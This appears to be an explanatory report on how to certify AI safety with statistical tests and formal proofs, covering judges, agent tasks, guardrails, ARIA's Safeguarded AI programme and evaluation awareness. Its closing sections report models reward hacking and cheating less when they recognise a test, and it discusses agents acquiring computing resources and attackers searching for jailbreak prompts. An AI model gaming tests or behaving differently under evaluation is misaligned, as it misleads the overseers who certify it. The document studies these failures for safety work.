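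The failures clustered around particular input values. On another template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when one fraction was 2/7. Kim and colleagues' method learns which values tend to produce failures, samples them more often, and weights the results to correct for the oversampling. At best, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. But it needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that produced too few, which are the very reliable ones a certification body would most want to measure.

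In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessively long answers, without access to the models' weights. Their method moves towards rare events in stages. For example, it can keep the tenth of prompts that produce the longest answers, generate more like them, and keep the top tenth again. The remaining prompts then represent 1% of the original population. This can take as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts are strings of tokens derived from random points in another model's vocabulary, though, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities are not estimates of what happens in deployment. They note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses realistic conversations, loses precision as failures become rare.

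*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) offers a different kind of guarantee. For a new prompt, it gives a minimum number of answers that the model will probably produce before the first unsafe one. The guarantee holds on average over prompts, so it can still be wrong for the most dangerous ones.

### Forecasts from the worst prompts

A test of 1,000 prompts gives little information about the worst prompt among 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict by extrapolation how likely that prompt is to produce a harmful behaviour. They measure each test prompt's probability p of producing the behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each score is, and extend it to one prompt in 100,000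 to get the forecast.

The tests of this method used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. An alternative that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, much as RoMA does, was too low 72% of the time. In most of the experiments, "harmful behaviour" meant one fixed sentence or keyword, whose probability takes little compute to calculate.

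Jones and colleagues could raise their forecasts until only 5% of the past ones were too low, but the forecasts could still be too low for a new model whose worst prompts follow a different pattern. As with RoMA, the sample can also miss a rare weakness, such as a phrase that appears in one in 50,000 prompts and reliably breaks the model. Such forecasts can help a developer decide where to test next, but they are not enough to justify a certificate.

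### What an imperfect judge does to a bound

Most tests for harmful answers use another language model as the judge. If p is the true failure rate, m the share of failures the judge misses and f the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, the failure rate that testers see is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose δ is 1 in 10,000 and the test requires 30,000 answers without a failure. A model that fails twice in 10,000 answers should not pass.

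| Failures the judge misses | Failure rate the testers see | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in 10,000 | 0.25% |
| Half | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.2 in 10,000 | 55% |

False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, even a perfect model will get about 30 flags in 30,000 answers, which gives an upper limit of 1.4 per 1,000, or 14 times the bound. People can reread 30 flagged answers in an afternoon. Missed failures are much harder to find because they are among the 29,970 answers the judge didn't flag.

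If testers know that the judge misses at most 20% of failures, they can compensate by requiring 37,500 clean answers instead of 30,000. To establish that 20% limit with 95% confidence, they need 14 genuine failures, all of which the judge catches. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, people would have to read about 140,000 answers to find that many. Testers could use failures produced on purpose, for instance by an unsafe version of the model, but these may be easier to spot than the real model's own. People could instead check a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. But to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these are failures, they would have to read 30,000 of them, as many as they would need to read to test the model without the judge.

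The figures above have the same problem. In three of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed words, even if it warned that the activity was illegal. Angell and colleagues used a judge trained for the purpose and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If theirs wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could be entirely due to its errors.

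### A hundred steps

Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a task, each step fails with probability 1 in 1,000, and any failed step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of ruin is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

Without independence, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the 100 probabilities, which is 10%. It reaches 10% if no task ever contains two failures, and is only 0.1% if all the failures fall in the same few tasks. *TRACE* (2026) applies the same inequality to conversations and notes that it is informative only when the sum is below 100%. With a failure rate of 1 in 100 per step, the sum is 100%, while independence would give a 63% chance of at least one failure.

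Dropping the independence assumption therefore loosens the bound only slightly here, as long as the total is small. It is harder to ensure that the rate of 1 in 1,000 holds for steps as they occur within the task, including after earlier mistakes. A test that starts every step from a clean state could easily give a lower rate.

Testing the steps of a single task separately does not save work. To keep a 100-step task's failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the failure rate per step must be below 1 in 100,000, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 steps without a failure. Testing the whole task takes 3,000 runs without a failure, which is also 300,000 steps, and requires no assumption about how the steps combine. Separate testing saves work only when the same steps recur in many different tasks.

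*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that are unsafe as a whole even though every exchange looks acceptable by itself. Adding up failures per turn would miss these. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) calculates a lower bound on the probability that a whole conversation stays safe. It takes the model's lowest probability of staying safe in any state and raises it to the power of the number of turns. Distinguishing between types of conversation roughly doubles this bound, but that doesn't help much in a long conversation. If each turn is safe with probability 95%, the simple bound after 100 turns is 0.6%, and doubling it gives only about 1.2%.

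Treating every failed step as a failed task is too pessimistic if agents can recover. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) restarted three GPT-5.6 models from 12 points where an agent had failed. Between 1 and 8% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model and on how the recovery strategy was chosen. More than half of all attempts failed because the model did not follow the test's protocol, so the low success rates may partly reflect the set-up.

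### Combining the failure rates of tools

Whether failures are independent matters much more when harm requires several safeguards to fail together. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that checks each tool call before the agent makes it. The monitor calculates the highest probability of a policy violation consistent with the measured failure rates, whatever the correlation between failures.

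In their example, an agent removes personal data from file A, joins the result to file B and emails it to another company. A classifier gives a 90% chance that A is sensitive and a 20% chance that B is. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. Data leaks if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails. Under independence, the second route has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the total is

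0.09 + 0.20 − 0.09 × 0.20 = 27.2%.

In the worst case, the tool fails only on sensitive files, so the second route has a probability of 10%. The tool also never fails when B is sensitive, which brings the total risk to 30%. A company that blocks emails at a risk of 30% would block this one, but would let it through if it assumed independence. Assuming independence can also cause much larger errors. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice, the assumption gives a 1% chance that both runs fail. The tool will probably miss the same data twice, so the true figure is close to 10%.

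The exact calculation covers every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate a slightly higher limit from pairs of facts. This calculation took about a quarter of a second on average for agent tasks. On recorded runs from two benchmarks, their monitor blocked every action whose worst-case risk was above the threshold. On one of the benchmarks, a simulation that assumed independence caught only 60 to 70% of these actions.

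These results show that the calculation works, but not that any agent is safe. The researchers used risk thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80% and generated the tools' failure rates at random. In real use, testers would measure each rate and calculate its upper limit, and the final bound would hold only if all those limits were correct at once. The method assumes that attackers cannot make the tools fail more often. It also needs a description of what each tool does to the data, which nobody can write in advance for an agent that writes its own scripts. Over long runs, the worst-case risk can approach 100% even if every tool is reliable.

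*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the guarantees of three separate safeguards in a similar way. If each safeguard works with probability 99%, all three work with probability at least 97%, however their failures are correlated. The paper lists as an open problem how to estimate such probabilities from an agent's records, where successive events depend on each other.

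### Tasks an agent should be unable to finish

For dangerous abilities, such as an agent acquiring its own computing resources, a certificate bounds the probability that the agent succeeds, so success counts as the "failure". Complete successes are rare, so evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent several times from a prepared state before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what evaluators can conclude if the agent fails every attempt.

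In a published test, two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. A reanalysis found that the test cannot exclude, at 97.5% confidence, a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone, because forty failures in a row would still happen one time in forty at that rate. If the milestones are independent, the chance of passing all four in a row at that rate would be 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000.

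What this implies for repeated attempts depends on whether the agent keeps its progress. If each milestone has a small success rate p, the chance of finishing k milestones within B attempts is roughly

Bpᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and

(Bp)ᵏ / k! if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

After the forty failed attempts, evaluators can allow up to 185 more and keep the chance of success below 1% if failures erase all progress, but only 10 more if failures erase none. An agent that saves its files is closer to the second case. The difference grows with the number of attempts. To bound the chance of success at 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators need about 1,200 failed test runs in the first case and 16 million in the second.

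These figures assume that, whatever has happened before, an agent that reaches a milestone by itself is no more likely to pass it than one that starts from the prepared state. The test does not check this assumption. If one hidden factor, such as a lucky wording of the instructions, decided whether an agent passed every milestone or none, forty failures would be compatible with an 8.8% chance of finishing the task in four attempts. That is over a thousand times higher than 1 in 17,000.

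### Distance from regulators' limits

Angell and colleagues' data support stricter upper limits than those that Nazeri and colleagues calculated. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts to 82% of the requests. The exact method gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for each of these, or 9 in 10,000 if the limits must hold for all 313 requests together. The 9 in 10,000 limit is just within the 1 in 1,000 that proved sufficient for the reactor protection software at Sizewell B. Both limits apply only to the exact wording of each request and depend on the judge being right. Kim and colleagues' figure of 2.5 in 10,000 is also below the reactor figure, but it covers one type of school maths problem. For agents, the best figure here is a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task, which applies to two old models and depends on an untested assumption.

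None of these studies gives an upper limit on harmful answers across the prompts that real users send. A developer could produce one now by drawing 30,000 conversations at random from its records and having people read them. This would take 500 hours at a minute per conversation. If the readers found no failures, the sample would support a bound of 1 in 10,000 per conversation. This method would also avoid the problem of models detecting that they are being tested. But a chatbot that is allowed to fail only once in a billion queries needs a bound 100,000 times stricter, and no automated judge is yet reliable enough to replace human readers at that scale.

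## Guarantees derived from proofs and models of the world

A random test shows how a system behaves on inputs like those the testers sampled. It gives much less assurance if attackers choose the inputs, if the system behaves differently when it detects a test, or if conditions change over the years. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. They propose proving safety bounds using a mathematical model of the system's surroundings.

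### A model, a specification and a verifier

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that a delivery robot hits someone in at most 1 in 10,000 deliveries. The verifier establishes whether the system meets the specification in the world model. The AI can be a black box if the verifier checks each output before it takes effect.

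The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate that approaches a correct limit as computing time grows, though the estimate may still be far off when the computation stops. They grade each part by how much safety it would give if someone managed to build it.

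| Part | Lowest grade | A middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | A complete encoding of everything people might want |
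| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proved limit on the failure probability, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider only verifiers of grade 8 and above strong enough, and they give standardised tests a 2. A grade 8 verifier can calculate, after a finite run, how much it has left uncovered. The top grades for the other two parts cannot be achieved for most uses. Even a perfect verifier is of little help if the world model is wrong.

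### A delivery robot

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, uses the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse without hitting workers or other robots. Suppose that each delivery takes it through ten blind crossings, and that δ is 1 collision per 10,000 deliveries. In the world model, a worker steps out at 1 crossing in 100, and the robot's sensor misses 1 worker in 1,000. The robot stops whenever the sensor detects someone, so the chance of a collision at one crossing is

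0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵.

Let v(k) be the chance of a collision when k crossings remain. The robot either has a collision at the next crossing or goes on to the other k − 1, so

v(k) = 10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × v(k − 1), with v(0) = 0.

It follows that v(k) is at most k × 10⁻⁵. For ten crossings, the limit is 10⁻⁴, which meets the bound. This result has no confidence level because it doesn't rely on sampling.

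Delgrange also describes how such a model can be wrong. The robot finds a rarely used shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts drive there. Suppose one of the ten crossings is on this shortcut, a forklift is there one time in five, and the sensor misses 1 forklift in 100 because it was designed to detect people. The chance of a collision at that crossing is then 1 in 500, and for the whole delivery it is about 21 in 10,000, or 21 times the bound. The proof is still valid, so rechecking it would not reveal the error in the model.

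Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a controller that is safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. By the same reasoning, when the proof already allows some failures,

real failure probability ≤ proved failure probability + nε.

ε must be at most 10⁻⁵ per crossing to keep the robot below 2 collisions per 10,000 deliveries. To establish this by observation with 95% confidence, engineers would have to watch about 300,000 crossings without seeing the model fail. That is 30,000 deliveries, as many as they would need to test the robot against its original bound without a proof.

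A model saves work when engineers can test its parts separately. About 3,000 staged encounters without a miss would show that the sensor misses at most 1 worker in 1,000, and engineers could reuse that result in other warehouses. But multiplying this miss rate by the rate at which workers appear assumes that the sensor detects workers just as well when they step out suddenly, and that nothing except workers ever appears.

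Engineers can also make the model more pessimistic. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. If a worker might step out at every crossing, the limit rises to about 1 collision per 100 deliveries, and the robot fails certification until it has a better sensor. They also suggest monitors that check during use whether the model still fits what the system observes, and a simple backup controller that takes over if it doesn't.

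### Bounds from several hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that considers many theories of how the world works, rather than a single model, and estimates the risk of each action just before an AI takes it. The paper compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee acts only when its most worried member finds the risk acceptable, the action is acceptably safe whichever member is right.

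A guardrail that gave full weight to every far-fetched theory of harm would block every action, so the guardrail weights the theories by Bayes' theorem. A theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data seen so far. When observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of its weight and the probability of harm it predicts. With enough data, that theory's prediction will be at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the proof doesn't specify how much data is enough.

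An agent's actions change what it observes next, so its observations are rarely independent. When they aren't, the guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction c of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If c is less than α times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − α the true theory is never dropped. As long as it is kept, the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts is an upper limit on the true risk. If there are 1,000 theories with equal priors and α is 5%, c must be below 1 in 20,000. In the warehouse, a theory with a weight of 1 in 1,000 that predicted forklifts on the shortcut would then be kept, and the guardrail would block the robot from taking that route.

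This guarantee requires that the list of theories includes the true one and gives it a prior above zero. It fails if, for example, forklifts affect the risk but none of the theories includes them. Someone must also have defined harm or supplied data about it. The theories' weights must be exact, but exact weights are usually impossible to compute. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate them with neural networks, but they do not yet have a way to correct for the networks' errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

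One experiment tested the guardrail on a game in which an agent chooses among ten levers up to 25 times, and the machine explodes if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so the theorem gives a guarantee only if c is below 1 in 1,024. When c was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. At intermediate values of c, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the hypotheses' predictions, which has no such guarantee.

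Because risks add up over the steps of a task, the guardrail also needs a stricter limit per action than per task. To keep the total risk of a 25-action task below 1 in 1,000, it would have to block any action with a risk above 1 in 25,000.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched to put this approach into practice. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Nine teams were working on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical sectors in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

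The programme has since moved away from that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the purpose because general models would probably soon have the necessary skills. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18 million went to proof-writing and proof-checking tools instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems, though the existing ones may finish.

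In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed a toolkit for AI agents that write proofs and eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. The projects' targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now focuses on proving that software is correct. This is useful but much less ambitious than bounding the harm a general-purpose AI might do in the world.

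Research on learned world models is at an early stage. Delgrange finds that current methods for verifying an agent while it learns need an accurate model in advance or fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large domains.

### Modelling the world

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, while any model of the physical world is an approximation. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but only to rule out bugs in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

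Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA only after proving that the sequence is harmless. The proof would require simulating years of a virus's activity in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed both a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens and an AI that verifies that the risk from any given sequence is below a bound. A commenter replied that they had proposed only the first, which is much narrower, but the second is open to Dickson's objection. The first is far more realistic because it needs a list of forbidden sequences and no model of the body, but the machine would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

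Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs a model that is good enough for one plan, while a verifier needs one that covers every plan. Their stronger argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least makes them explicit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing library answers that someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

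The objection is more serious when the operating domain is harder to control. A warehouse owner can make the warehouse fit the model by closing a door or banning forklifts from an aisle, but a chatbot's developer can't control what people do with its answers.

### Specifying harm

Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and on facts the chatbot may not know, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. For example, a chatbot trained to avoid a list of forbidden words can give the same dangerous advice in other words.

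One proposed way to handle safety properties that are hard to define formally is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly clear. This works for physical accidents, though not for bad advice. Another proposal is to use a stricter condition than necessary, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world, but this may make the AI less useful.

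They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal specification. Sampling tests are an exception. In the specimen X-ray certificate, three radiologists judge scan by scan what counts as a collapsed lung. A proof needs that definition in advance, as a formula or a neural network used in place of one, and any mistakes the network makes carry over into the guarantee.

### Finding the proofs

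Formal verification has worked on real systems. In a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But Ammann notes that the effort of writing such proofs has grown steeply with system size.

AI has greatly weakened this objection for ordinary software. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science, with a proof that was machine-checked in Lean (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). A system that can do this can plausibly take over much of the expert labour that made verified software expensive. ARIA still considers it an open question how far AI can extend such proofs to industry-grade software, and announced funding to investigate this in *From Patching Bugs to Proving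 Them Gone*.

Trained neural networks are harder to verify. According to the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a few billion weights are far more than verification tools can handle, and a proof that ignores the computer's rounding errors may not apply to the network that actually runs. Many networks also fail under slight disturbances, so even a better theorem prover couldn't prove them robust. One way around these problems is to replace the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a tool that examined a network trained to add numbers and rewrote what it had learned as a short program. His team then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example.

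Better theorem provers do not remove the objections about modelling the world and specifying harm. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). AI that writes proofs speeds up verification. It might also suggest that the warehouse model should include forklifts, but someone still has to check whether the warehouse has them. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still examine.

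### What complexity theory implies

For a common type of neural network, deciding whether some permitted input violates a simple condition is NP-complete. If someone finds such an input, anyone can check it quickly. A method that quickly answered the question for every network of this type could also be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly. Each unit in these networks is either on or off, so a verifier that tries every combination for n units may have to check 2ⁿ cases.

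The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. If it had been true, verifying a network would also have taken exponential time in the worst case. The refutation removes this reason to expect exponential time, but network verification is still NP-complete, because that result never depended on the hypothesis. P versus NP remains open, so there may be a method whose running time grows only as a power of the network's size, but nobody has found one.

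The refutation does not make large networks practical to verify. A running time that grows more slowly than an exponential can still be far too long. For example, 2^(n/log₂ n) is about 2^50,000 when n, the number of variables, is a million. Translating a network into 3-SAT also adds variables for every weight, and a network with 1,000 units can have hundreds of thousands of weights. Solving the translated problem could take longer than trying the units' on-off combinations directly. However, all these results concern the worst case, and developers can choose designs that are easier to verify.

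### Checking a proof without trusting its author

Proofs appeal to regulators because checking a proof can be much easier than finding it. The robot's developer could submit the ten limits, from 1 to 10 per 100,000, and the regulator would only have to check that each is high enough given the one before. It wouldn't matter whether an honest engineer, a careless one or an untrusted AI had produced them. For systems with too many states to list, Ammann describes neural networks that serve the same purpose as the robot's ten limits and are far easier to check than to find.

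Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code, which a regulator could read in full. Proofs involve no test data that could leak to the developer, and Dalrymple argues that a proof is much harder for an AI to game than a test, because the proof must cover every case. Rival countries could also check each other's proofs without trusting each other much. Tegmark goes further and wants to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the rules for selling drugs.

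A single bad input proves that a network is unsafe, but proving that a network is safe means showing that no bad input exists, which may take an extremely long argument. Whether every safe network has a short proof of safety is an open question in complexity theory.

The regulator also has to read the proof's assumptions. The robot's certificate would list ten crossings, the two rates and no vehicles, and an inspector who had visited the warehouse could object to the assumption about vehicles. Listing the assumptions is an advantage over a test report, which may not mention vehicles at all.

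Finally, someone must show that the proof describes the machine in use. Dickson points out that a buyer cannot easily rule out a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a chatbot's user cannot see what is running on the server. Dickson therefore expects proofs about physical systems to need intensive, continuous inspection. Ammann accepts that the problem is unsolved and suggests adapting methods from supply-chain security and cryptography, including proofs that others can check without seeing a company's secrets. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that a file matches the verified version of the robot's software, but an inspector still has to check that the robot is running that file and has the sensor the engineers tested.

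## Why a correct calculation can certify an unsafe system

The proof about the warehouse robot was valid, but the robot exceeded its bound because the model didn't include forklifts. Certificates based on tests can fail in a similar way. The calculated limit is meaningful only if the test cases resemble real use, nobody is searching for the system's weak points, the system behaves the same way after the test as during it, the developer didn't keep submitting versions until one passed, and the definition of failure covers the harm that matters. Any of these premises can already be false when someone signs the certificate.

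### Test cases and real use

Trivial changes in how a request is written can change a language model's safety score. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) took 160 harmful requests from a safety benchmark and produced 20 versions of each, with the same meaning but small differences in wording, punctuation or capital letters. They tested 11 open models on every version, and another model judged the 35,200 answers. The safety score (roughly the share of requests refused) differed between the best and worst formats by at least 5 percentage points for most of the models, and by 20 points for Mixtral 8x7B.

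These figures are gaps between average scores, though Levy and Perl cite them as the rate at which models switch between refusing and complying. The share of requests that switched could be larger, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The best and worst of 20 scores will differ somewhat by chance, but for the median model, 11 of 45 pairs of formats differed significantly. Chance alone would produce about two, so the effect is real. The models were small or old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may be steadier.

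A difference in request format can invalidate a certificate. Suppose a chatbot refuses every harmful request in the testers' format but complies with 20% of those in another format. The testers could try 3,000 requests in their own format, see no failures and certify a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If 2% of users' harmful requests come in the other format, the true failure rate is 4 in 1,000.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that no benchmark can guarantee how a model will behave after release, because nobody knows which features of an input determine the output. Engineers expect a car that survives a crash at 100 km/h to survive a slower one, but they have no comparable theory for prompts. That is a good reason not to extrapolate from one prompt format to another, but it doesn't rule out testing before release. A tester who draws requests at random from real use will get the formats in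 roughly the right proportions without any theory. Perl, who co-wrote the paper, later proposed certificates with Levy.

OpenAI has tried this kind of sampling. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next answer. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The forecast rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release.

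The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying a measure used in training without doing what the developers wanted. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. With a bound of 1 in 10,000, the model would have passed and then exceeded the bound by a factor of 3.5. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one, for example in how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A representative test therefore needs realistic tools as well as realistic prompts.

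The sample also left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attachments, so a certificate based on it would have to exclude them from the operating domain. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they were better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Before they sign, auditors can check whether the test inputs represent real use by mixing them with a sample of real inputs and training a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier succeeds, the two sets differ, and someone has to find out whether the difference affects failures. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors caught developers testing a product meant for all of Europe on data from three countries, a mismatch this check would expose. But a new kind of product has no past users to sample from. Outside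 auditors may also lack access to a company's records, though Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats still gave informative, if weaker, forecasts.

### Attackers

Suppose that one prompt in a million makes a chatbot give working instructions for a nerve agent. A test on random prompts could correctly estimate that the chatbot will fail about once in a million queries from people who aren't trying to break it. But someone who uses a program to try a million random prompts has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it and post it online. If copies soon make up one query in 10,000, the failure rate will be about 100 times higher than the estimate.

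Liu, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, propose a certificate for image classifiers that takes some attackers into account. Testers draw images at random and run a known attack program, which alters each image within a fixed limit to make the classifier get it wrong. The quantity they bound is

max over attack settings of P(right before the attack and wrong after it).

For each setting, the testers calculate how likely such a good result would be if the classifier violated the bound. The classifier passes only if this probability is low enough at every setting, so the testers don't need to correct for the number of settings. Trying every setting would be slow, so they use a search algorithm to look for the one with the highest probability, and apply a stricter pass mark in case the algorithm misses it.

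The experiments used a bound of 10%, a permitted error rate of 5%, and a sample of 1,000 images. Against one attack, the probability for ResNet-50, a standard network, was 2.9% when the attacker could make changes of size 0.16 and 13.4% at size 0.17, so a slightly stronger attacker could turn a pass into a fail. Liu and colleagues do not let the size vary like the other settings, because nobody could control the risk from an attacker who can make changes of any size.

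The bound covers one named attack of a fixed size, whatever its settings. It doesn't cover other attacks, including ones not yet invented. In the experiments, the classifiers withstood larger changes from an attack that saw only their outputs than from one that used their weights, so a certificate for the first attack could overstate a classifier's safety if its weights leaked. The bound is also an average over random images, while a real attacker can choose the image. If an attack works on 10% of images, an attacker picking images at random needs ten tries on average to find one that works.

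Liu and colleagues present their method as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their performance. The method gives useful evidence about known attacks, but outsiders won't restrict themselves to the attack named on the certificate. To cover deliberate attacks, it may be better to certify effort than probability, for instance that ten skilled people with stated access spent 500 hours trying to break the system and failed. If someone later broke it in an afternoon, that would show the certificate was out of date.

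### Systems that recognise a test

Advanced language models often notice that they are being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it would otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance, and criticises Anthropic for not estimating how far its model Claude Mythos 5.2 departs from it. Anthropic did report that in 43% of its automated audits, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. That figure doesn't show whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous.

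Some models can behave better when they believe they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it.

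In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found the opposite bias. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

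Running more trials doesn't correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of cases when it recognises a test and 34% when it doesn't, and it recognises every test. After 1,000 trials, the calculated upper limit on its cheating rate will be about 8.5%. After a million, it will be 7.04%. The extra trials estimate the model's behaviour in tests more precisely, but it will still cheat in 34% of cases with users.

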